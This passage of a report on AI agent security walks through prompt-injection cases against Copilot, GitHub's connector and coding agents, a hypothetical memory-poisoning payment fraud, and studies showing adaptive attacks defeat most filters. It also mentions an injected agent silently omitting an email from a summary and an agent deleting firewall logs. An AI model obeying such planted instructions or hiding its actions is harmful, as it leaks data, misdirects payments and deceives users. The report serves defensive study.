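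Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers. This is weaker reassurance than in the EchoLeak case, where Microsoft, which operates Copilot, confirmed that there were none.

### Why closing one channel leaves others

EchoLeak and ReLeak came from one research team, but other teams broke into Copilot in the months between them. The Next Web describes Reprompt, an attack on the personal version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on the business version that required the victim to click a link. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the stolen data left through Bing's image search.

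Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but the ReLeak team then found another way to get data out through Bing. They reported three flaws between 29 July and 20 August.

In February 2026, the security company Rubrik reported an attack called ChatMate, in which instructions in an uploaded document let an attacker send commands to the victim's Copilot and receive the answers. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* reports that Copilot's sandbox was designed to have no internet connection, but the computer running it had one. Microsoft fixed this flaw in April. By 20 August, the ReLeak researchers had reported a different way out of the sandbox.

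These cases suggest that blocking known routes is an unreliable way to prevent theft. The approved list in EchoLeak was a reasonable precaution because it limited which sites could supply images. But it worked only if no approved site would contact an unapproved one. One service on the list would fetch any address, so an attacker who knew about that service could bypass the list.

Microsoft owns Teams, Bing, the document software and the sandbox, so it is better placed than almost anyone to find routes for leaking data, but it still missed some. New features can also add routes. For example, an assistant that gains the ability to create documents or run programs could leak data through them.

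Researchers find flaws, Microsoft fixes them, and nobody has reported a stolen document, so one could fairly say the system is working. But the fixes take time. Judging by the reported dates, Microsoft took between four and sixteen weeks to fix each ReLeak flaw, and up to five months to fix EchoLeak. Until a flaw was fixed, any criminal who independently found it could have used it.

The series of flaws doesn't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, because researchers have strong reasons to study such a widely used product. Microsoft paid Rubrik $48,000 for its report. Willison lists 14 earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel that let data out. Such a fix protects the data from that attack, but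 leaves the model just as easy to mislead.

A company that uses Copilot can't close these channels itself, because they are inside Microsoft's services. But it does control what its employees can access, and therefore what Copilot can retrieve for them when it follows an injected instruction. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to review access permissions and monitor for suspicious links.

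### A public issue that exposes private code

Data can also leave through a feature that works as its developers intended. GitHub is a service where programmers store code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone can report a problem with a public project by filing an "issue". A programmer who wants to change the code submits a "pull request", which shows the proposed change.

GitHub's official MCP server is a connector that lets AI agents use GitHub's features. Willison describes an attack on it that researchers found in 2025. The connector could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests, so it combined all three parts of the trifecta.

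1. An attacker files an issue in a public repository and includes instructions for an AI agent.
2. The repository's owner asks an agent to deal with the open issues.
3. The agent reads the instructions and uses the owner's access to read private repositories.
4. The agent creates a pull request containing the private information, where the attacker can read it.

In EchoLeak, the attacker had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved sites. The GitHub attack needs no obscure web service to carry the data, because publishing code is one of GitHub's main purposes. Removing pull requests would make the connector much less useful. A more promising defense may be to prevent an agent working on a public project from accessing the owner's private ones.

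Coding agents can be vulnerable even without a connector of this kind. Willison's collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The agent read a web page presented as a software integration guide. Instructions on the page, in text too small for a person to notice, led it to collect passwords and code from the user's files and send them out through its browser.

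A user can also create the trifecta by combining connectors that are each harmless alone. Suppose the company gives its invoice assistant a web browser to check suppliers' addresses. The assistant already reads untrusted content from the mailbox and private data from the accounts system. The browser lets it send that data out, because it can now request a web address that contains a supplier's bank details. An attacker could then steal those details without exploiting a flaw in any of the connectors. Willison points out that vendors can't protect users from such combinations, and that MCP encourages users to create them.

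### A fraudulent payment without any stolen data

An attacker who wants money may have no use for an outward channel. The invoice assistant keeps notes from earlier sessions, and a fraudster could exploit this as follows:

1. The fraudster emails the company while posing as a regular supplier. The email says that the supplier has changed banks and asks the company to update its records. It doesn't include an invoice.
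2. The assistant saves a note with the new account number.
3. Three weeks later, the real supplier sends a real invoice for goods that the company has received.
4. The assistant finds its note and prepares the payment with the fraudster's account number.
5. The clerk checks the supplier's name, the amount and the purchase order. They are all correct, so the clerk releases the payment.

This is an attack on integrity, not confidentiality. The assistant has leaked nothing, so the attack does not involve the lethal trifecta. The company may not discover it until the supplier asks about the unpaid invoice.

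Every step uses access that the company deliberately gave the assistant, and the payment system receives a valid credential. As OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes, such a credential doesn't establish which specific actions are authorised. Here the company authorised the assistant to pay the supplier, but not to decide which account was the supplier's.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, the assistant would need supervision, and the clerk does supervise it. The attack succeeds because the clerk checks the wrong details. The clerk would find the changed account number by comparing the payment with the verified supplier record, provided the assistant can't edit that record.

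The example also shows a problem with applying the rule to each session separately. The note carries the false account number into a new session, which is supposed to be free of hostile text the model read earlier. The company would need to treat its assistant's notes as untrusted content whenever they draw on outside email. It should probably also count saving a note as a change of state, since a note can affect payments weeks later.

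Researchers have shown that an attacker can plant lasting instructions in a real assistant's memory. In August 2026, Varonis published CoSnitch, an attack on Microsoft Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, part of the attack used a web page that planted instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked for a summary. The instructions remained even if the user changed passwords or set up a device again. Varonis reported the attack to Microsoft in December 2025, about eight months before the fix, and found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

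Other attacks on integrity and availability are simpler. An agent with permission to delete files can destroy them, and one that manages a mailbox can hide a supplier's complaints. In both cases, the attacker benefits or causes damage without receiving any data.

### Evidence of real attacks

Researchers carried out the EchoLeak, ReLeak and GitHub attacks as demonstrations, and the attack on the invoice assistant is hypothetical. Such demonstrations are common, and Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams published different attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team showed that a browser extension could fake a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker didn't need to mislead the model with injected text, because the software failed to check whether the click was real.

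There is much less evidence about what criminals do. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. This is the most direct sign from 2026 that people other than researchers are interested in the technique. But developing a tool is several steps short of stealing from a company, and it doesn't show how many attacks have been attempted or have succeeded.

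The available statements indicate no known harm from the Copilot attacks. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, found no reports of criminals exploiting SearchLeak. Varonis and Cato said much the same about CoSnitch and ReLeak.

How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack. Data that leaves through Teams or Bing passes through services that employees use every day. In the GitHub case, the stolen code would appear in a pull request from the owner's own account, and in the invoice case, the payment log would show a routine payment released by a clerk. Companies may also mistake a successful injection for an ordinary error by the assistant. On the other hand, many criminals may have had little reason to learn a new technique, because they can already deceive employees with false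 invoices and fake login pages.

The expected loss from a type of attack is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average damage from each success. Researchers' demonstrations provide evidence about the success rate and the possible damage, but almost none about the number of attempts, so a company that connects an agent to its accounts can't reliably estimate its annual losses from published cases. It can start to collect its own evidence by recording each action and what the agent read before it. With only a payment log, an investigator could see that the assistant had used the wrong account number, but would struggle to connect the error to an email from three weeks earlier.

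## How well models and filters resist injection

Microsoft's repairs to Copilot closed routes through which data could leave, but they didn't stop the model from following hidden instructions. To make this less likely, developers train models to ignore instructions in emails and documents, mark untrusted text so the model can recognise it, and use filters to catch hostile messages before the model reads them. The best models of late 2026 resist nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but how much a company can conclude from this depends on how hard the testers tried.

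### Training the model to rank its sources

Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model which sources of text to obey when they conflict. The system prompt usually ranks highest, followed by the user's request and then tool results. The developer trains the model on conversations in which these sources conflict, and rewards answers that obey the higher-ranking one. If an invoice asks the reader to reply with a list of the company's other suppliers, a well-trained invoice assistant should treat the request as invoice text rather than as an instruction, and continue the task a clerk gave it.

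OpenAI reports that the model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). It failed about once in 10,000 direct tests and once in 35 indirect tests. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads a mailbox. The two sets of tests may not be equally hard, so the gap doesn't prove that the training works less well on emails than on typed commands.

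StruQ, short for "structured queries", takes its idea from the parameterised queries that protect databases:

1. The application puts the instruction in one slot and the data in another. It separates them with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data.
2. The developer trains the model on examples, some of which have a stray instruction in the data slot. The correct answer in each example ignores it.

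A database enforces its slots, whereas a model only learns to respect them. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, place StruQ in the same family as SecAlign, a later method that also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. For each input with a stray instruction, the developer prepares a good response, which does the user's task, and a bad one, which obeys the attacker. Training then reduces this quantity:

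```
loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )
```

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to a response, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. β is a positive constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. StruQ's examples contain only good answers, so they don't directly penalise obeying the attacker. SecAlign's loss does, but only for the attacks in its training examples, and the formula doesn't limit how the model responds to attacks worded differently.

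### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes the input rather than the model. The host puts delimiters around untrusted text or encodes it, for example by inserting an unusual character between the words, and states in the system prompt that text in this form is only data. If the host marks every word instead of using a pair of tags, a sender can't end the marked passage early by imitating the closing tag.

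A simpler technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the email so that the model reads the request last. Companies can use both techniques on a model they rent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting with a detection product called Prompt Shields.

### Detectors

A detector is a second, usually much smaller model that classifies text as safe or suspicious. The host runs the detector on each email before the main model reads it, and withholds or cleans anything the detector flags. Some detectors also check the main model's output. A company can add a detector to an existing agent and replace the detector when new attacks appear.

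False alarms are a serious problem in a mailbox where attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. Out of 10,000 emails, it would flag about 101, and about 100 of those would be harmless. A clerk reviewing them would probably start releasing everything. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

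Two other designs examine how a text affects a model's behavior instead of how the text is worded. Data Sentinel tells a test model to repeat a secret key and ignore the email that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the email has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the clerk's request with a neutral request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the email probably caused it.

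### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. Most had done very well when their inventors tested them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tuned against the particular defence they face.

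Every attack followed the same cycle. The attacker wrote candidate texts, scored how well each one did against the defended system, kept the most promising and used them to write the next batch. The team ran this cycle in four ways:

- Gradient methods calculate how small changes to the input would alter the model's output.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write more effective attacks.
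- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the best texts so far.
- Human red-teaming relies on people's ingenuity. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero. Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had kept the rate as low as 1%. The reported rate for Meta SecAlign, a model Meta trained with the SecAlign method, was 2%. The table shows how the injection defences performed under adaptive attack.

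| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to respect slots | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on good and bad responses | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect hostile text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 71% |
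| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text diverts a model | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The team mostly evaluated each defence with the test its inventors had used, so the table isn't a ranking. For StruQ, an attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, whereas in AgentDojo the attacker had to get an agent to carry out a task. The two jailbreak defences did no better, with attacks succeeding 96% to 100% of the time.

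Many of the successful injected texts presented the harmful action as an administrative step in the user's task, which a detector can't flag without also flagging a lot of ordinary business correspondence. Models with special training often failed against text that imitated system messages, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's source partly from its style. Attackers did better against MELON once they knew how it worked, which suggests that some of its protection came from secrecy.

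On a subset of the tests, the human contest participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. A defence counted as failing if any one participant beat it. This is a sensible way to count for a company whose accounts address is public, because anyone can write to it.

These attackers had unusual advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests they saw the confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster who emails the invoice assistant may get no reply. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much computing an attack took, arguing that a defence offers no real security if someone can break it by running ordinary hardware for a day. They still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. A company can therefore learn little from their study about how its agent will handle crude attempts, but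 the study does show that the near-zero rates came from weak tests.

### AgentDojo and later retests

In 2024, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works through tasks with simulated tools. Some of the tools' results contain planted instructions. The benchmark records whether the agent obeys them and whether it completes the user's task, so a defence can't score well overall by making the agent refuse everything.

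However, the planted instructions don't change in response to a defence, and developers can train against similar ones. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such benchmarks create a false sense of security. It adds that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions, so the benchmark also reveals little about how much performance suffers when a defence makes agents rigid.

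Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about adaptive attacks. Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). In August 2026, Ma, Xiao and colleagues argued in *ROPE* that attackers can easily evade both protective prompts and detectors by rewording their text. They had an interest in this conclusion because they were proposing a rival defence, which checks tool calls outside the model.

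The best evidence that models can resist injection comes from newer training methods such as SecPO. Attackers were far less successful against it than Nasr and colleagues were against older methods, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tests were different.

### A public contest against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI developers took part in the research. The 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

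A version of Meta SecAlign was among the 13 models, so at most 8.5% of the attempts against it succeeded. That figure is a share of all attempts, including every participant's failed drafts. The 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported for the same kind of training is instead the share of test cases in which a long search ended with a working attack. A defence can therefore stop most individual attempts and still be almost useless against someone who keeps trying.

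In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker's email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks complete, so the user misses the deadline. A clerk who reads only the invoice assistant's answers could be deceived in the same way.

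Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so the researchers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. That claim seems too strong, because more skilled attackers might have done better. Successes also accumulated at a steady rate throughout the contest, so the participants weren't running out of ideas when it ended.

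### Where models stood in late 2026

Gray Swan builds benchmarks from attacks used in its contests, and developers quote the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time.

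Other developers' models did much worse in that comparison. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. One attempt against Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another developer, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

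Google then reported even lower rates for its Gemini 4 models. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Carbon resisted every attack in Gray Swan's benchmark, and 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Argon. About five weeks later, Gray Swan published its own results, in which some attacks succeeded against both models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates within 15 attacks as 2.5% for Carbon and 2.3% for Argon. The results may differ because Google counted fewer attempts per scenario or used an earlier version of the benchmark.

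Models now differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. In the same tracker, attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives an attack success rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A company could therefore lose most of its protection just by switching to a cheaper model.

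Gray Swan also does private work for AI developers, but Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia helped it develop 12 other benchmarks for the tracker, and Nvidia's model still had the worst injection result, which is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence.

Attack success rates also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% once Anthropic turned on extra safeguards. In a web browser, the rate before safeguards was about 31% for Opus 4.8 and 3.7% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on.

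These safeguards include a filter on what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. Filters that fail when attackers study them may still catch much of what a resistant model lets through. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but even if those were a random sample, the true share in which an attack could succeed might still be as high as 2.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. They were not a random sample of what criminals will try, so the real uncertainty is greater.

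### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, thinks existing benchmarks rely on simple tasks and outdated attacks. Its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, starts with tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor then inserts attacks modelled on those its researchers have discovered in real systems. The tests measure whether the attacker achieves a harmful goal, such as stealing data, deploying ransomware or manipulating a system without permission.

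On 22 November 2026, the leaderboard covered 22 models, with success rates from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. The table compares five models that also have Gray Swan results.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% (December) | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% (December) | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% (July) | 10.0% |
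| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% (July) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% (December) | 50.0% |

The July and December results may come from different versions of Gray Swan's test, since its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now refers to version 2.0. Even so, the two companies broadly agree on which models are strong and which are weak, but not on the size of the risk. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times as often in FrontierBreach as in Gray Swan's test, even though the FrontierBreach leaderboard lists only five attempts (k = 5) and Gray Swan allowed 15.

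Small differences among the top-ranked models mean little. All 22 rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 210, which would mean 5 successes against Carbon and 9 against Argon. The ranges for these two scores overlap, given PromptArmor's margins of error of 2.2 percentage points for Carbon and 2.9 for Argon. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium effort, which limits how much the model reasons, so results may differ at other settings.

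PromptArmor benefits commercially if customers believe that models are vulnerable, and it advertises its high success rates as a strength of the benchmark. This incentive could influence which attacks it includes, and therefore the success rates. It matters less for the finding that attacks still work on every model tested, because a verified success is valid no matter who finds it. PromptArmor's claim to have the only known benchmark with any success against Carbon no longer holds, given Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate.

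The leaderboard also shows how quickly a model's resistance can change. Grok 4.7 had a rate of 33.3%, compared with 91.4% for the older Grok 4.5. A company that tests its agent once and then accepts model updates automatically will soon be relying on test results for a model it no longer uses.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker can send more than one email. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

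```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If an agent resists 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic measured a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker, and describes this as a meaningful risk.

Several published results show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares these and other measurements with the formula's predictions. The last row uses the email assistant that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested, where an attacking model could revise each email up to 15 times.

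| Model or agent | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Email assistant | 0.67% | Up to 16 | 10% | 96.7% |

The formula gives too high a figure for the Claude and GPT models because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate is 1%. From that average, the formula predicts that an attacker who makes 100 attempts per scenario will succeed at least once in 63% of them. The correct figure is 43%, because repeated attempts don't help in the scenarios where attacks never work.

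The formula's figure for the email assistant is far too low because the attacker learned from each failure and became more likely to succeed with each attempt. A company can't predict which pattern it will face. A criminal who sends the same crude message 100 times may have a lower chance of success than the formula gives, while one who can practise on a copy of the model may need to send only one email.

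Even a single email can give the attacker several chances, because the host sends the whole sequence back to the model at every step. Wen and colleagues measured this effect in agents without defences. In tasks with four steps, injected instructions succeeded 60.5% of the time when the agent first read them at step one, 15.4% at step two, 5.9% at step three and 0% at step four. The tasks may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests a higher risk for the invoice assistant, which usually opens the email first and does everything else afterwards.

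### Why a benchmark rate is not a breach probability

A model's measured failure rate depends on the attackers and the scenarios as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts in the public contest and 4.7% in the benchmark of strong attacks, partly because contest participants submitted many poor attempts.

The probability of a breach depends on the unknown number of attacks, the attackers' skill, whether the agent has the tools the attack requires, and whether a later check would stop the harmful action. Benchmark designers fix all these conditions in advance.

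Suppose the invoice assistant receives 100 independent hostile emails in a year, each with a 1% chance of making it prepare a false payment. The chance of at least one false payment in the queue is 63%. If the clerk catches nine out of ten false payments, the chance that the company pays one falls to about 10%. If the clerk checks only the supplier's name and the amount, and the attackers change only the account number, that chance stays at 63%, even though the model's benchmark score is the same in both cases.

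Buyers often lack basic figures on how well models resist injection. When VentureBeat compared what three AI developers disclosed, only one had published how the success rate of attacks rose as the number of attempts increased from 1 to 200. A company choosing a model can ask the developer for these figures and ask whether the attackers in the tests knew about the defences.

### Should companies treat injection as an ordinary risk?

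Injection may be becoming a risk that companies accept because they can't eliminate it, like card fraud and deceptive emails to employees. Companies estimate their losses from those risks and buy insurance. The success rate of injection within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that Opus 5's resistance excited him more than any of its other scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a model fails rarely and each failure costs little, the savings from using an agent could easily exceed the losses.

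Security specialists usually want a limit on what the most capable attacker can do, because attackers look for the weakest point rather than trying points at random. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests can never prove a defence robust and can only show that a serious attempt to break it failed. Willison (2026) applies this reasoning to a challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

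Statistics can't settle Willison's objection. If the 6,000 attempts were a random sample of all future attacks, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%, but they don't represent what a better attacker would try. Schneier similarly thinks that preventing injection is impossible in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

The comparison with card fraud depends on whether losses average out. A bank suffers many small frauds that are mostly unrelated, so next year's total is fairly predictable. Injection losses could be more concentrated. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several developers, so a criminal with one good method could use it on many companies in the same week. A shared model also has an advantage, because once someone notices an attack on one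 customer, the developer can protect the others. But Microsoft's fixes for Copilot took weeks or months.

It is therefore reasonable to rely on a low attack success rate when delegating work in which a failure does little harm and is easy to reverse. If the invoice assistant misfiles one message in a thousand, the company can find it and move it. A low rate is also a good reason to choose one model over another, since a model with a 2% rate will stop many real attacks that would succeed against a model with a 90% rate. For payments, the company also has to consider the largest possible loss, which a low rate doesn't limit. If the assistant can release any sum to any account, a single failure could empty the company's bank account, even if the model had resisted the previous 6,000 attempts.

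## What an agent is permitted to do

An agent's privileges limit how much damage it can do to a company if it is misled. A privilege is anything that a user, program or agent is technically able to read, change or send, whether or not anyone wants it to. For example, the invoice assistant's access to the mailbox might include the power to delete messages, even though no clerk has ever asked it to.

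The usual rule for assigning privileges is least privilege: every program and user should have only the access the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among their design principles for secure software in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They also included separation of privilege, which means preferring a lock that needs two keys to a lock that needs one. The invoice assistant follows this principle if it can prepare payments but only a clerk can release them.

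Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because the agent's job changes with every request. The agent needs to be able to prepare payments when a clerk asks it to pay an invoice, but when the clerk asks for a summary of the morning's mail, that ability helps only an attacker.

### The confused deputy

Even a program with no unnecessary access can misuse the access it has. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold computing time on shared machines. The deputy was a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The Swiss university EPFL summarises what happened:

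1. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language. It saved them in a system directory called SYSX, and had permission to write to the files there.
3. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for the debugging output.

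The customer had no right to change the billing file, BILL, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, attributes this to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler could write to the customer's files on the customer's behalf and to the system's files on its own, and nothing limited each authority to its purpose.

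Hardy wrote that the incident convinced him computers need capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. With capabilities, a customer would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file instead of just a name. The customer would have no ticket for BILL, so the trick would fail. An access control list, the more common arrangement, records who may use each object. It wouldn't stop the trick, because the compiler is on the list for BILL.

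The compiler held its authority over SYSX at all times, whereas a ticket gives authority for one request. The invoice assistant's service account also gives it standing authority. A supplier's email can name an account number, much as the customer named a file, and the payment system checks only that the assistant may prepare payments. If the clerk's request instead gave the assistant a ticket for one payment to the account in that supplier's verified record, the email could still mislead the model, but the ticket wouldn't work for any other account.

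### Whose access the agent uses

A company can let an agent use a person's access, share a service account with other programs, or have an identity of its own.

| Arrangement | What a misled agent can reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's full rights | Everything that the user can reach, including systems unrelated to the task | The user's name, often with no sign of whether the person or the agent acted |
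| A shared service account | Everything that any program using the account needs | The account's name, but not which program acted or for whom |
| A separate identity with short-lived credentials for one task | What the task needs, until the credentials expire | The agent's name, and the task and user if the company records them |

Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants access, and call it the "unit of accountability". Ten agents that share a service account are a single principal, so an investigator can't tell from the account's name which one changed a contract. If an attacker takes over one agent, shutting off the account also stops the other nine.

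The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The company should keep a register of its agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and for high-impact actions the agent should receive them only when it needs them, so that a thief has little time to use a stolen one.

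An agent with its own identity can act on behalf of people who don't have the same access, as the agent that deleted the firewall logs did. The company therefore has to check the user's rights as well as the agent's.

A company also has to check an agent's permissions at the right time. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company deploys an agent that sorts customer-support tickets, but checks the agent's permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component. The agent keeps relying on the old permission decision, so the attacker can use the agent to reach account-management functions that should require a fresh check for each request. From there the attacker moves to agents that handle billing and refunds.

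To protect against this, the agencies refer companies to zero-trust guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. A zero-trust system verifies each request, even those from inside the network. But the agencies also warn that standards for securing agents are immature and that controls designed for people don't always suit agents.

Logs need protection, since an agent that can edit them can remove evidence of an attack. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it goes through.

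### How a procurement agent gains too much power

The agencies' hypothetical example of a procurement agent shows how a company can gradually abandon least privilege through a series of convenient decisions. The table pairs each stage with a precaution. The agencies recommend most of these precautions elsewhere in their guidance.

| What happens | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|
| To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems | Separate access for each task |
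| The company reviews this access only when it first deploys the agent | Regular reviews and permissions that expire |
| Other agents come to rely on the agent's output and trust its actions | A check on each request, whichever agent sends it |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges | Narrower access for the tool than for the agent |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments in the agent's name | A person's approval, and logs that link each action to the original request |

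The agencies call the first problem scope creep. Their other examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just its user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both would work well in normal use, so nobody has an obvious reason to remove the extra access.

Trust between agents spreads the damage further. If agent A does whatever agent B asks, anyone who controls B can also use A's access:

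```
reach of B = privileges of B ∪ privileges of A
```

Suppose a company's invoice assistant can mark payments as checked but can't release them, and a second agent releases any payment the assistant has marked. An email that misleads the assistant can then get a payment released, even though the company's permission settings would still show that the assistant can't release payments.

### Combining the limits

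A safer design allows an action only if several independent limits all allow it:

```
effective authority = user ∩ agent ∩ task ∩ source
```

Here ∩ means what the sets have in common, and "source" means whoever wrote the text the agent is acting on. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to process an invoice from one supplier, and the company lets suppliers check the status of their own payments.

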